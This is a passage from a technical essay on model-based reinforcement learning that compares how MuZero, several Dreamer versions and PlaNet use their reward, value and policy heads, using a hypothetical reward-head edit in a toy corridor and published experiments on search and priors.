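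V = (O + γ¹⁰R) / (1 + γ¹⁰)

With a discount of 0.997, that is 51% observed reward and 49% predicted reward. Including predicted reward does no harm in ordinary training, because a separate loss keeps fitting the reward head to the observed rewards, so the two totals agree.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, simplify the target by treating the search value as equal to the value head's output, which removes the reward head from the target. This works for their purpose of explaining why MuZero's training works, but it would fail for an agent with an edited reward head. They also prove that several different world models can give correct values for every policy, and that planning with any of them produces an optimal policy. Correct values alone therefore don't determine what a world model must predict at each step, and MuZero's separate reward loss adds a further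 constraint.

MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero, searches old experience again with newer networks. Its value targets use the output of a recent copy of the value head instead of ν, so they include no predicted rewards. The reward head can still influence the value head, because it affects which actions the agent takes and because all the heads share the latent states that training shapes.

The value head can also be wrong when the reward head is right. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) prove in *λ-models* that MuZero's value loss is biased in environments with chance events, even if the world model is perfect. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 4 or a state worth 0. In training, the model may imagine the good state when the environment produced the bad one. The loss then pushes the value of the imagined good state towards the return from the real bad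 one. Over many such mismatches, the two estimates move towards 2. The error depends on how much the possible next states differ in value, so it matters little in a nearly deterministic game. Where the bias does matter, a search that relies on leaf values optimizes for something slightly different from the rewards used in training.

### What the policy prior adds

The policy prior isn't part of any return, but it affects how many visits each action gets, and the agent acts on visits. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what this amounts to. They showed that the proportions of visits approximately solve an optimization problem:

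maximize over y: Σ q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

Here y gives the probability of each action, and q(a) is the search's estimate of each action's return. The first term is the expected return from choosing actions with those probabilities. KL(P, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) log(P(a) / y(a)), which is 0 when y matches the policy prior P and grows as they differ more. So the search behaves as if it were maximizing return minus a penalty for departing from the prior.

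The weight of the penalty is λ = c√N / (A + N), where A is the number of available actions. It shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so in a longer search the estimates have more influence and the prior has less. With two actions and c = 1.25, λ is 0.17 after 50 simulations and 0.044 after 800.

The exact solution gives each action a probability of λP(a) / (α − q(a)), with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the prior gives "left" 99% and "right" 1%, but the search has found that "right" is better by 0.1 on the rescaled range from 0 to 1. The solution gives "right" only about 2% after 50 simulations, but 57% after 800. The estimates are the same in both cases, and the preferred action changes only because the penalty is weaker after 800 simulations.

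Grill and colleagues prove that if this solution stays fixed during the search, each action's share of visits differs from the share the solution gives it by at most (A − 1) / (A + N), where A is the number of actions and N is the number of simulations. With 50 simulations, this limit is about 2 percentage points for two actions, but it is a weak guarantee for the 18 actions of a full Atari controller, where it is 25 points.

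Their experiments are consistent with this. They built a version of MuZero that uses the exact solution when it searches, acts and learns. On Ms. Pacman, it did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move, and about equally well with 24 or more. The original does worse with few simulations partly because visit counts lag behind the estimates. After the search finds a good path, it may need many more simulations before the counts reflect it.

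The search may never visit an action with a low prior probability. In the corridor, if "right" has a prior of 1%, its exploration bonus stays below that of "left" until "left" has had 98 visits. MuZero scores the return of an untried action as 0, so "right" can't make up the difference. With 50 simulations, the search would never try going right from the middle cell, and no edit to the reward head at T1 could make the agent turn round there. During training, MuZero mixes random noise into the prior at the root so that the search sometimes tries actions it would otherwise neglect.

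The penalty works more like a habit than a second goal, because it depends on which actions the agent takes, regardless of where they lead. Training fits the prior to the visit counts of earlier searches, so in the edited corridor the penalty favours going left only because going left used to bring the larger reward. The search can override the penalty if it has enough simulations.

The prior is useful, though. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) replaced the tree search in trained MuZero agents with a breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed, even when the search used a perfect simulator instead of the learned model. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, following the prior worked much better than picking the action with the highest value.

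Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value head makes larger errors after actions that the agent rarely takes, because it has had little training on what follows them. The prior keeps the search away from most of those errors. A real agent that had always walked left would have had little training on the right half of the corridor, so its leaf values there could be wrong for reasons unrelated to the edit.

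## How predicted reward shapes Dreamer's actor

The reward edit never changes a frozen Dreamer agent's actions, because the agent doesn't run a search that would use the edited reward to choose them. The reward head affects behaviour only through training, when its predictions go into the returns that the critic and the actor learn from.

### What the agent computes when it acts

Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 acts by sampling from its actor, whose only input is the latent state. Lowering the predicted reward at T1 from 4 to 1 doesn't change that state, so a frozen agent in the middle of the corridor still walks to T1. Editing the critic has no effect either. Reversing the sign of every predicted value would make MuZero favor losing moves in chess, but the Dreamer agent would still walk to T1. Redirecting it would require changing the actor's weights or the latent state it receives.

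### From predicted rewards to the actor's weights

During training, DreamerV3 draws 16 sequences of 64 steps each from its store of past experience. Each of these 1,024 steps provides the starting state for an imagined rollout of 15 steps, or 16 states including the first. The actor samples the actions, the world model predicts the next latent states, and the reward head predicts the rewards. Another head predicts whether the episode continues (c = 1) or ends (c = 0).

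DreamerV3 then works backwards along the rollout to calculate a return for each state. In the notation of Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, who use the same returns, this is

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here r is the predicted reward and v is the critic's estimate. At the last state, the return is v. With λ at 0.95, each step takes 5% of its estimate of the future from the critic and 95% from the rest of the rollout. This mixture is called a λ-return.

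DreamerV3's discount is 0.997. If every step brought the same reward forever, the 15 predicted rewards would directly supply only about 3% of the return at the start of a rollout, and the critic would supply the rest. The predicted rewards' direct share is close to the 4% for a typical MuZero search path in Atari. But Dreamer's critic learned most of its estimates from earlier returns of this kind, so predicted rewards also account for most of the other 97%.

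The same returns train both networks. The critic outputs a probability distribution over possible returns, and its loss, −Σ ln p(Rₜ | sₜ), is low when it gives the calculated return a high probability. Its mean output is the v in the formula. The actor's loss is

−Σ [Aₜ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + ηH], with Aₜ = (Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S)

π(a | s) is the probability the actor gives to the action it sampled. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout turned out than the critic expected. A positive advantage makes the sampled action more likely in that state, and a negative one makes it less likely. S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, so large returns get scaled down and small ones don't get scaled up. The last term is a small bonus for randomness (H is the entropy of the actor's probabilities, and η is 0.0003).

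This method, called Reinforce, uses the predicted reward only to score how well a sampled action turned out. The first Dreamer used the reward head more directly. Its actions were continuous, such as the force on a joint, and every step from action to return was a differentiable neural network. Hafner and colleagues could therefore calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted rewards and values, and adjust the actor to increase them. The world model stays fixed during this step, so the actor can't raise its returns by changing the reward head to predict higher rewards.

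Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) tried both methods for DreamerV2 in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*. They found that Reinforce worked much better on Atari, while gradients through the world model worked much better for continuous control. DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for both kinds of task.

The choice of method affects when an edit to the predicted reward changes the actor. If someone overwrites the reward head's output at T1 with a fixed 1, DreamerV3 can use that number straight away. The first Dreamer's actor would get no gradient from it, because a fixed number has no slope. The edit would affect that actor only after the critic had learned the new number.

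### Continuing imagination training in the corridor

Now suppose imagination training continues after the edit, while the world model stays fixed and still predicts a reward of 1 at T1. Suppose also, for now, that the critic learns only from imagined rollouts.

An actor that always goes left reaches T1 from any cell within 11 moves. A 15-step rollout therefore covers the whole corridor, and every return changes in the first update. Returns change most for the cells nearest T1, because less of their return comes from the critic's old estimates. With the corridor's discount of 0.97, the return in the first update for a cell d moves from T1 is 0.97ᵈ⁻¹ × (4 − 3 × 0.95ᵈ⁻¹).

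| Moves from T1 | Critic before the edit | First return for going left after the edit | Return for going left once the critic has caught up | Return for going right to T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 3.76 | 1.22 | 0.94 | 1.57 |
| 6 (the middle) | 3.43 | 1.44 | 0.86 | 1.72 |
| 11 (beside T2) | 2.95 | 1.63 | 0.74 | 2.00 |

Most tasks are far longer than one rollout. A Minecraft episode can last 36,000 steps, so the critic has to pass the effect of an edited reward to states more than one rollout away. If we shorten the corridor's rollouts to three steps, only the three cells nearest T1 at first produce returns that include the edited reward. Once the critic has learned lower values for those cells, rollouts from the next three cells end in a state with a lower value. The change therefore reaches the middle cell in the second round and the cell beside T2 in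 the fourth. A real critic is a neural network that generalizes between similar states, so the spread would be less orderly.

In experiments with the first Dreamer, Hafner and colleagues also trained an actor without a critic, using only the predicted rewards inside each rollout. The version with a critic was much more robust to changes in rollout length.

Lower returns for going left don't immediately train the actor to go to T2. In the first update, going left from the middle has a return of 1.44, while the critic predicted 3.43. The negative advantage makes the actor less likely to go left and, because there are only two moves, more likely to go right. This effect fades as the critic's prediction falls. Once the critic predicts 0.86 from the middle, going left no longer has a negative advantage, so training doesn't push an actor that still mostly goes left to change unless it samples something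 better.

The actor probably won't learn to go to T2 from the middle cell. If it samples "right" once and then turns back, it reaches T1 on the eighth move, for a return of 0.81. Going straight to T1 returns 0.86, so training discourages the step right. The actor would have to sample "right" six times in a row to reach T2 and receive its higher return.

DreamerV3 mixes 1% of uniformly random choice into the actor's probabilities, so each of the two moves always has a probability of at least 0.5%. At that minimum, the chance of six moves right in a row is about 1.6 in 100 trillion. The cell beside T2 is a much easier place to start, because a single move right brings a return of 2, while the critic's estimate is only 0.74. If 1% of the rollouts start there, about ten in each update do, and one of them begins with a move right about every 20 updates. Once the actor has learned to go right from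 that cell, the critic's estimate for it rises towards 2, and the actor can then learn to go right from the cell next to it after a single move too. The actor learns to go right from each cell in turn, back to the middle.

This requires recorded experience near T2, since rollouts start only from states the agent has visited. DreamerV3 stores up to 5 million steps, so states from its early exploration may still be there. If they aren't, the actor could keep walking to T1 for a very long time, even though the reward head correctly predicts that T2 gives more reward than the edited T1.

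The first Dreamer's method wouldn't solve this problem in a continuous version of the corridor. Its gradients follow the local slope of the predicted returns, and even after the critic has caught up, the values rise from 0.74 beside T2 to 1 beside T1. The slope points left almost everywhere, so the actor would learn to turn only if its rollouts came close enough to T2 for the reward there to affect the gradient.

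### Recorded rewards in the critic's training

DreamerV3's critic learns from both imagined rollouts and recorded sequences. Hafner and colleagues include the recorded sequences to improve the critic's estimates in environments where rewards are hard to predict. They give the imagined loss a weight of 1 and the replay loss a weight of 0.3. The journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), keeps the same weights. The first two versions of Dreamer had no replay loss for the critic.

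According to PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, the replay loss's target for a recorded state combines the real reward that followed it with an estimate of later rewards, taken from the imagined return of the next state. The loss also adjusts the latent states, so recorded rewards can influence the actor's input as well as the critic.

An edited reward head therefore only partly determines the critic's values, because the critic also trains on recorded data. In the cell beside T1, the critic's target is 1 in imagined rollouts and 4 in recorded walks into T1. With weights of 1 for imagined rollouts and 0.3 for recorded walks, the critic settles at (1 × 1 + 0.3 × 4) / 1.3 = 1.69.

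This compromise could produce behaviour that neither set of rewards favours. When the actor enters T1 in imagination, it gets 1. If it instead paces back and forth beside T1 for all 15 steps, it gets no reward, but the critic's inflated estimates give the rollout a return of about 1.20. Going to T2 would be worth 1.47, but that takes eleven consecutive moves right from beside T1, so the actor is much more likely to discover pacing first. Without the replay loss, the critic's estimate for the cell beside T1 would settle at 1 and pacing would return only 0.71, so the actor would have no such reason to stop short of T1.

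For a longer task, we can repeat the constant-reward calculation we made for MuZero's value head, where O is the total return implied by the real rewards and R the total implied by the edited reward head. Predicted rewards directly supply a share a = 3.2% of an imagined return, and recorded rewards supply a share b = 5.7% of the return along a long recorded sequence. The critic then settles at

V = [(1.3 − 0.3b)aR + 0.3bO] / [(1.3 − 0.3b)a + 0.3b]

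That is about 70% predicted reward and 30% recorded reward. The replay loss weakens the reward head's influence on the critic but doesn't remove most of it.

*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024), an earlier variant, replaced image reconstruction with other predictions, including the value of each recorded state. It has a value head that learns from recorded rewards and helps shape the latent state, and a separate critic that learns from predicted rewards and trains the actor. After a reward edit, the two would assign different values to T1, and the actor's returns would depend on the critic, which had learned from the edit.

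### Dreamer 4 starts from human play

Dreamer 4 learns in three phases. First, the world model learns to predict video. Next, the policy head learns to copy the actions of human players, while the reward head learns to predict the rewards in the same recordings. In the third phase, imagination training, Hafner and colleagues update only the policy and value heads and leave the rest of the agent, including the reward head, unchanged.

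An edit made just before the third phase has no effect on the copied policy, because copying uses recorded actions and no predicted rewards. If the human players had always walked to T1, the agent would too. Rewards influence the copying indirectly, because the team trained the policy head only on recorded sequences in which a player completed one of 20 tasks.

The edit matters more during imagination training than it would in DreamerV3, because the value head learns only from predicted rewards and its own estimates. No replay loss brings back the recorded 4, and nothing corrects the reward head. The team also tried updating the whole network in this phase. This helped slightly but kept fitting the reward head to the recordings, which would gradually undo the edit.

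The policy's loss ignores the size of the advantages and uses only their sign. It sorts the imagined actions into those with a positive advantage (D⁺, which also includes zero) and those with a negative one (D⁻):

½ · mean over D⁻ of ln π(a | s) − ½ · mean over D⁺ of ln π(a | s) + 0.3 · mean of KL(π, π₀)

Minimizing this makes the actions in D⁺ more likely and those in D⁻ less likely. Suppose one edit lowers the predicted reward at T1 to 1.9 and another lowers it to 1. From the middle cell, T2 is then better by 0.09 after the first edit and by 0.86 after the second. In DreamerV3, the second edit would affect the actor about ten times as strongly. In Dreamer 4, both edits affect the policy equally, as long as the value head is accurate enough to get the signs right. But a small prediction error can then affect the policy as much as a large real difference.

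The last term penalizes departures from π₀, a frozen copy of the policy learned from human play. In Dreamer 4, this penalty has a fixed weight of 0.3. MuZero's search behaves as if it had a similar penalty for departing from its policy prior, but that penalty weakens as the search runs longer.

A simplified case gives a sense of its strength. Imagine a batch in which every state is the middle cell, "right" always has a positive advantage, "left" always has a negative one, and both moves turn up. Let p be the present probability of going right and q the probability in the copied policy. The first two terms push the log-odds of "right" upwards with a constant strength of 0.5. The penalty pushes back with a strength of

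0.3 · p(1 − p) · [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))]

If the human players went right 1% of the time, this never exceeds 0.36, and the policy reverses completely. If they went right 0.01% of the time, the two forces balance when p is about 28%, and the policy gets stuck there. The penalty therefore matters most when the edited reward favours an action the human players almost never took.

In Minecraft, imagination training with predicted rewards improved the policy beyond the behavior it had copied. It raised success rates and shortened the time needed to reach each item, with larger gains for harder items. The finished agent crafted an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes.

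Unlike earlier versions, Dreamer 4 takes a task label as input to its policy, reward and value heads. In the diamond test, a fixed sequence of labels led the agent from one item to the next. Changing the label, unlike editing the reward head, can therefore redirect a frozen Dreamer 4.

### Dreamers that plan or keep learning while they act

Several agents from 2026 change when the reward head matters, but NE-Dreamer (Bredis and colleagues) does not. Although it learns its latent states by predicting the next observation's encoding, it trains its actor and critic on imagined rewards much as DreamerV3 does.

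*Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) adds a planner to a Dreamer-style agent but uses it only while collecting training data. The planner compares 256 imagined sequences of eight actions by their predicted rewards plus the critic's estimate at the end. The agent takes the planned action only if its predicted return exceeds that of the actor's own sequence by more than two standard deviations, measured across repeated rollouts of the actor's sequence. Otherwise, it takes the actor's action, as it always does at test time.

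A reward edit could therefore change this agent's next move during training, but it wouldn't necessarily send the agent to T2. From the middle cell, going to T2 has a return of 1.72 after the edit, but until the critic learns the new reward, walking left and pacing near T1 for the rest of the eight moves has a return of 3.04. The planner has the same weakness as MuZero's search when the reward head and the value estimates don't match.

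The planner also changes what the actor later learns, because it changes the recorded experience. On three tasks that need precise manipulation, the actor succeeded 53% of the time after training with Tran and Yu's full method, compared with 32% when the agent took every planned action and 8% for the original agent. The full method also adds a bonus to the first imagined reward until some time after the agent's first success, so early in training the actor learns from this bonus as well as the reward head's predictions.

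Planning can also continue after training. Spieler and Behnke's *Dream-MPC* (2026) starts from a few action sequences proposed by the policy, then uses gradients through the world model to improve their predicted rewards and final values. They built it mainly for other agents but also tested it with Dreamer. With this planner, Dreamer uses its reward head each time it chooses an action, which makes it a decision-time planner like MuZero and PlaNet.

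In *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026) kept most of the agent learning during the test. At every step, the world model, reward head, actor and critic learn from a mixture of old training data and the current episode. Only the image encoder and decoder stay frozen. This raised DreamerV3's score from 46 to 185 on their largest two-dimensional maze, where the agent sees only a small area at a time. The improvement could come from retraining the actor on better imagined returns or from giving it a latent state with a better memory of the maze, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

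In the corridor, such an agent could respond to a reward edit mid-episode, but its training would also begin correcting the edited reward head from recorded rewards of 4. The agent returns to its saved weights at the start of each episode, so an edit to those weights would reappear each time.

### The reward head's opposite roles in MuZero and Dreamer

Apart from these variants, MuZero uses the reward head in every search, but its value head can learn mostly from real rewards. Dreamer doesn't use the reward head to choose individual actions, but its critic learns mostly or entirely from predicted rewards. The table shows how much of the value head's learning would come from predicted rewards in two of the examples above if the reward head were held at an edited output.

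| Agent | Uses the reward head to choose an action | Share from predicted rewards, constant-reward task | Share from predicted rewards, cell beside T1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Yes | 49% | 0% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| DreamerV3 | No | 70% | 77% |
| Dreamer 1, 2 and 4 | No | 100% | 100% |

The two designs therefore respond to a lasting edit on different timescales. MuZero can change its next move, but its value head still biases the search toward T1 as it keeps learning from real walks there. Dreamer's next move stays the same, but with enough imagination training and enough experience near T2, the edited reward can change the critic and then the actor, until the agent goes to T2 without using the reward head.

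## What remains when the search is removed

MuZero can also act without searching. Its policy prior gives a probability for every action in the current state, so the agent can sample its moves directly from the prior. It then acts like a Dreamer agent with frozen weights, and editing the output of the reward or value head can't change its next move. If MuZero played just as well this way, its prior would already contain most of what the search would decide, and the reward and value heads would have mattered mainly during training.

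### Five versions of MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this in 2020, on eight tasks. Three are simulated control tasks: swinging up and balancing a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah run, and getting a humanoid to stand. Two are the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero. The others are Minipacman (a toy version of Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes), Sokoban, and Go on a 9×9 board against Pachi, a program that plays at strong amateur level.

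MuZero normally uses search to produce the targets that the prior learns to match, to pick the actions that generate training experience, and to pick actions at test time. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the full search in different combinations of these uses. They used a search only one step deep to produce targets, and sampled from the prior to pick actions. They scaled every score so that 0% is an untrained agent and 100% is the full MuZero.

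| Version | Learning targets | Actions in training | Actions at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One-step search | Prior | Prior | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Prior | Prior | 68.5% |
| Data | One-step search | Full search | Prior | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Prior | 90.3% |
| Learn+Data+Eval (full MuZero) | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

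The last two versions train the same way and differ only at test time, so 90.3% is what remains after removing the search from a trained MuZero. By the end of training, most of the benefit of searching is already in the prior's weights.

In a separate test, Hamrick and colleagues compared the scores of 70 fully trained MuZero agents with and without search on seven tasks, excluding Go. Search added 7.4 percentage points.

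The medians hide large differences between tasks. Here are the raw scores behind the last two versions:

| Task | Prior only at test time | Full search at test time | Share of full score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 203 | 620 | 32.6% |
| Cheetah | 840 | 886 | 94.8% |
| Humanoid | 692 | 788 | 87.7% |
| Hero | 29,970 | 29,917 | 100.3% |
| Ms. Pacman | 41,960 | 45,347 | 92.5% |
| Minipacman | 300 | 310 | 96.8% |
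| Sokoban (puzzles solved) | 85% | 97% | 88.1% |
| 9×9 Go (games won) | 40% | 72% | 55.5% |

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that only Acrobot and Go benefited strongly from search at test time. Sokoban is arguably a third case, because without it the agent kept 88% of its full score but the share of puzzles left unsolved rose from 3% to 15%.

Some of these losses may come from the sampling rather than the missing search. An agent that samples its moves from the prior will occasionally make an unlikely one, and in a pendulum-balancing task, a single badly timed push could lower the score a lot.

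The search that trains the prior doesn't need to be deep. When Hamrick and colleagues limited it to two steps during training, the prior still reached reasonable strength, even in Sokoban and Go. With their Atari discount of 0.995 and a constant reward, about 1% of a two-step path's return comes from the reward head and the rest from the value head. A prior trained this way therefore learns mostly from comparisons between leaf values.

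They also repeated part of the experiment with a world model that reconstructs its observations, as Dreamer versions 1 to 3 do. This barely changed the scores of the three versions they tried across five tasks. The main exception was Acrobot, where the Learn version had earned nothing and now earned some reward. So the small benefit from search at test time doesn't seem to depend on MuZero's unusual latent states.

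### Shorter and longer searches

The original MuZero paper had already reported similar evidence. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested agents trained with 50 simulations per search on all 57 Atari games, using different numbers of simulations. The agents still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and eventually fell a little. The researchers suggested that the prior had "learned to internalise the benefits of search" by the end of training.

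Their closer look at Ms. Pacman complicates this a little. The agent without search scored below the searching agent throughout training. It always took the prior's most probable action, so unlucky sampling can't explain the gap. The search kept finding improvements that the prior had not yet learned.

In Go, longer searches helped far more. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the network with searches of about 0.1 seconds, and its play kept improving as they increased the search time to 10 seconds per move. It also matched AlphaZero at every search length they tried.

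Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found a similar split between games in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained smaller MuZero agents on five games with 16 or 18 simulations per move, then tested them with a range of simulation counts, up to thousands. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), more simulations kept helping. In Pong they made no difference, because the agent already got the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues think the likely cause is errors in the world model, which build up along long imagined paths and are larger in Atari than in board games.

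Giving the search a perfect simulator removes those errors. When Hamrick and colleagues did this in Ms. Pacman, the score more than doubled at 625 simulations, whereas extra simulations with the learned model had no clear effect. However, the simulator had an unfair advantage because it contained information the agent can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. Across all seven tasks, the median gain from the simulator was only about 2 percentage points.

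*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) examines when a search is worth the time it takes. Its agents are like AlphaZero and search with a perfect simulator, but some of the games keep running during the search, and the policy network supplies quick moves on its own until the search ends. A small extra network sets each search to last one, two, three or four frames, with 32 simulations per frame. In Tetris, it used the shortest search almost only on nearly empty boards, where any sensible placement will do, and longer searches on crowded ones. The agent scored 45.6, compared with 27.6 for the best fixed search length.

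Even the shortest of these searches has 32 simulations, so the experiment doesn't test the policy network alone. But it does suggest that search helps mainly in certain situations. A MuZero agent that keeps 90% of its score without search might choose the same action as it would with search in nearly every position, but a different one in the few where the choice matters most.

### Keeping the search and removing the prior

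The breadth-first search that Hamrick and colleagues tried does the reverse, because it ignores the prior. Its performance collapses even with a perfect simulator, which suggests that the value head, the only learned component left in that search, misjudges actions the agent rarely takes. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five possible actions once, and the agent then takes the one with the highest estimate.

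A made-up example shows how quickly such errors could ruin an agent's play. Suppose one Sokoban move is worth 0.9, and the value head estimates it exactly because the agent makes such moves often. The other four moves are worth 0.5, but the agent has rarely tried them, so their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each bad move then has a 9% chance of an estimate above 0.9, so an agent that picks the move with the highest estimate would choose a bad one about 32% of the time. Over 20 such moves it would almost certainly make at least one mistake, and some mistakes in Sokoban can't be undone. If the prior gave the four bad moves a combined probability of 1%, an agent that sampled its moves from the prior would make a mistake in only about 18% of 20-move sequences.

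The breadth-first search differs from MuZero's search in other ways, so the missing prior may not explain the whole collapse. It scores each action by the highest value found beyond it and picks the action with the highest score, whereas MuZero averages the values and picks by visit count. Taking the maximum favors overestimates, which averaging can cancel out. Guei and colleagues found that averaging predicted values over 15 or 30 imagined steps made the errors much smaller in Go but made no difference in Pong, where the errors tended to go in the same direction.

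*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating the prior by keeping the tree search but giving every action the same prior probability. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and Breakout. In Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with a perfect simulator.

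The value head can't have caused these failures, because He and colleagues had removed it from the search. Instead of using a predicted value at each leaf, their search took random actions in the world model and added up the predicted rewards, so it compared actions by predicted reward alone. The failures came from the learned world model, which must have been predicting the wrong latent states, the wrong rewards or both.

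He et al. also measured those prediction errors. They started from states the agent normally visits and compared the model's predicted total reward with the actual total for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, world models saved early in training also made large errors about the policies that the same agents learned later. A search that relied on such a model might not identify a better policy even if it came across one.

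When He and colleagues restored the prior, searching by predicted reward beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but not in Breakout. The complete MuZero, which also uses its value head, beat the sampled prior in all three tasks, so the benefit of searching in Breakout probably came from the value head.

Researchers have since found related value errors in other planning agents, mostly ones for continuous control. These agents simulate many sequences of actions, carry out the start of the best one, then plan again. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) traces persistent overestimation in one of them, TD-MPC, to a mismatch between the planner and the policy network. The planner chooses the actions in the training data, but the value function's training targets depend on actions from the policy network, and the data may not cover those actions. *The Surprising Difficulty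 of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same mismatch. Adding a planner to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts through its policy network, increased its overestimation and worsened its performance.

Besides the overestimates that can lead a planner to bad actions, a value function can also produce underestimates. Spieler and Behnke tested a value function from TD-MPC2, the successor to TD-MPC, that had been trained without planning. They used it to evaluate the actions of a much stronger policy for making a simulated dog run. Its estimates were far too low and nearly the same for every episode. Underestimates like these can make a planner pass over good actions.

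### Whether the value head can still be the goal

The breadth-first experiment seems to count against the value head as a candidate for MuZero's goal. The value head had looked like a strong candidate because leaf values make up most of the return in a typical Atari search. But if MuZero's goal were to reach states with high predicted values, it should play well when it always picks the highest-valued action, and it played terribly that way.

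But "terrible" here means that the agent earned little reward from the environment. Under the comparison criterion, the value head is still the breadth-first agent's goal, perhaps more clearly than it is MuZero's, because no prior interferes with the comparison. The agent chooses the actions with the highest predicted values, and those predictions are often wrong. An agent can pursue a goal that serves its designers badly, so the collapse doesn't refute the comparison criterion.

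The value head alone is still a poor guide to what the ordinary MuZero will do. Someone who expected MuZero to pick the action with the highest value would be predicting the breadth-first agent's moves instead. Predicting MuZero's own moves also requires the prior, which largely determines which actions the search examines. Editing the value head at states the prior steers the search away from might therefore not change MuZero's behaviour. The reward head has the same problem, since He and colleagues' search failed when it compared predicted rewards without the prior's guidance.

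With enough experience of every action, the agent in the corridor would have a value head that is accurate everywhere, and the prior would only save time. A defender of the value head could therefore argue that all these errors are mistaken beliefs. In harder tasks, though, the prior strongly influences what the agent does, and therefore what it experiences. Even a perfect value head depends partly on the policy, because it estimates the return under the agent's own behaviour.

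The value head is sometimes reliable in unfamiliar states. Guei and colleagues found that when they ran the world model past the end of a Gomoku game, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps. This is probably because MuZero's training covers the first few steps beyond the end, and the estimates stay accurate for a little longer than that.

### Why equal scores don't locate the objective

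Training pushes MuZero's prior towards the search's choices, so the two should end up agreeing on the training task. He et al. suggest that where search adds little at test time, the policy network may already have reached the optimal policy. The search then has nothing left to improve, so removing it doesn't hurt performance. We therefore can't conclude from the 90.3% that nine tenths of MuZero's goal is in its prior, or tell whether the prior or the search would determine the action if they disagreed.

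Suppose two MuZero agents in the corridor both use 50 simulations per search. In the middle cell, the first agent's prior gives "left" 99%. The second agent stopped training earlier, and its prior gives "left" only 60%. Each agent takes the most-visited action when it searches and the most probable action under its prior when it doesn't. Both walk from the middle to T1 with or without search, for a return of 3.43, so each keeps 100% of its score when the search is removed.

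Suppose we change the predicted reward at T1 from 4 to 1. The first agent still goes left, because "right" has such a low prior probability that 50 simulations never try it. In the second agent, the exploration bonus makes the search try "right" by the eighth simulation at the latest, so this agent may go right instead. We could not have told from the agents' original scores which agent's next move the edit could change.

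A large gain from search doesn't show that predicted reward is the objective. Schrittwieser and colleagues' Go agents improve greatly with longer searches, but those searches compare value estimates, not predicted rewards. Removing the search shows how much the comparison helps, but not whether the compared numbers come from the reward head or the value head.

An experiment can show which component controls the behaviour only if the prior and the search can disagree. To allow this, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on only 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned world model, search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they dropped sharply. Search helped more with a perfect simulator, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what an agent trained on the new mazes could reach. By 3,125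 simulations, even the agents with the simulator were getting worse.

Even when a simulator computes where each action leads in an unfamiliar maze, the search still depends on a prior and a value head trained on the old mazes. Hamrick and colleagues point out that if those two networks don't generalise, planning can't make up for it, and if they do, the agent may not need planning. The scoring rules were the same in every maze, so this experiment tested whether search could find new routes to the same rewards. Testing whether it would pursue different rewards requires changing the reward.

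## Supplying a trained world model with a new reward

The experiments closest to the reward edit in the corridor keep what an agent has learned about its environment and give it a different reward. Most of the researchers wanted one world model to serve several tasks and were not asking where an agent's goal sits. We can still work out from their designs what has to change before behaviour follows the new reward, and how much effort that takes.

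### PlaNet's search over action sequences

PlaNet is the simplest case because it has no value head and no policy network. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, built it to control simulated bodies and machines from camera images. It picks each action by the cross-entropy method:

1. It starts with a normal distribution for each of the next 12 actions, with mean 0 and variance 1.
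2. It samples 1,000 sequences of 12 actions from these distributions.
3. It runs each sequence through the world model and adds up the rewards that the reward head predicts.
4. It keeps the 100 sequences with the highest totals and fits new means and variances to them.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has done ten rounds, then takes the mean for the first action.

When the next image arrives, the search starts again from mean 0 and variance 1, so nothing carries over from the old plan. Each action requires 10 × 1,000 × 12 = 120,000 predicted rewards. The total for a sequence is the undiscounted sum of its predicted rewards, with no leaf value added.

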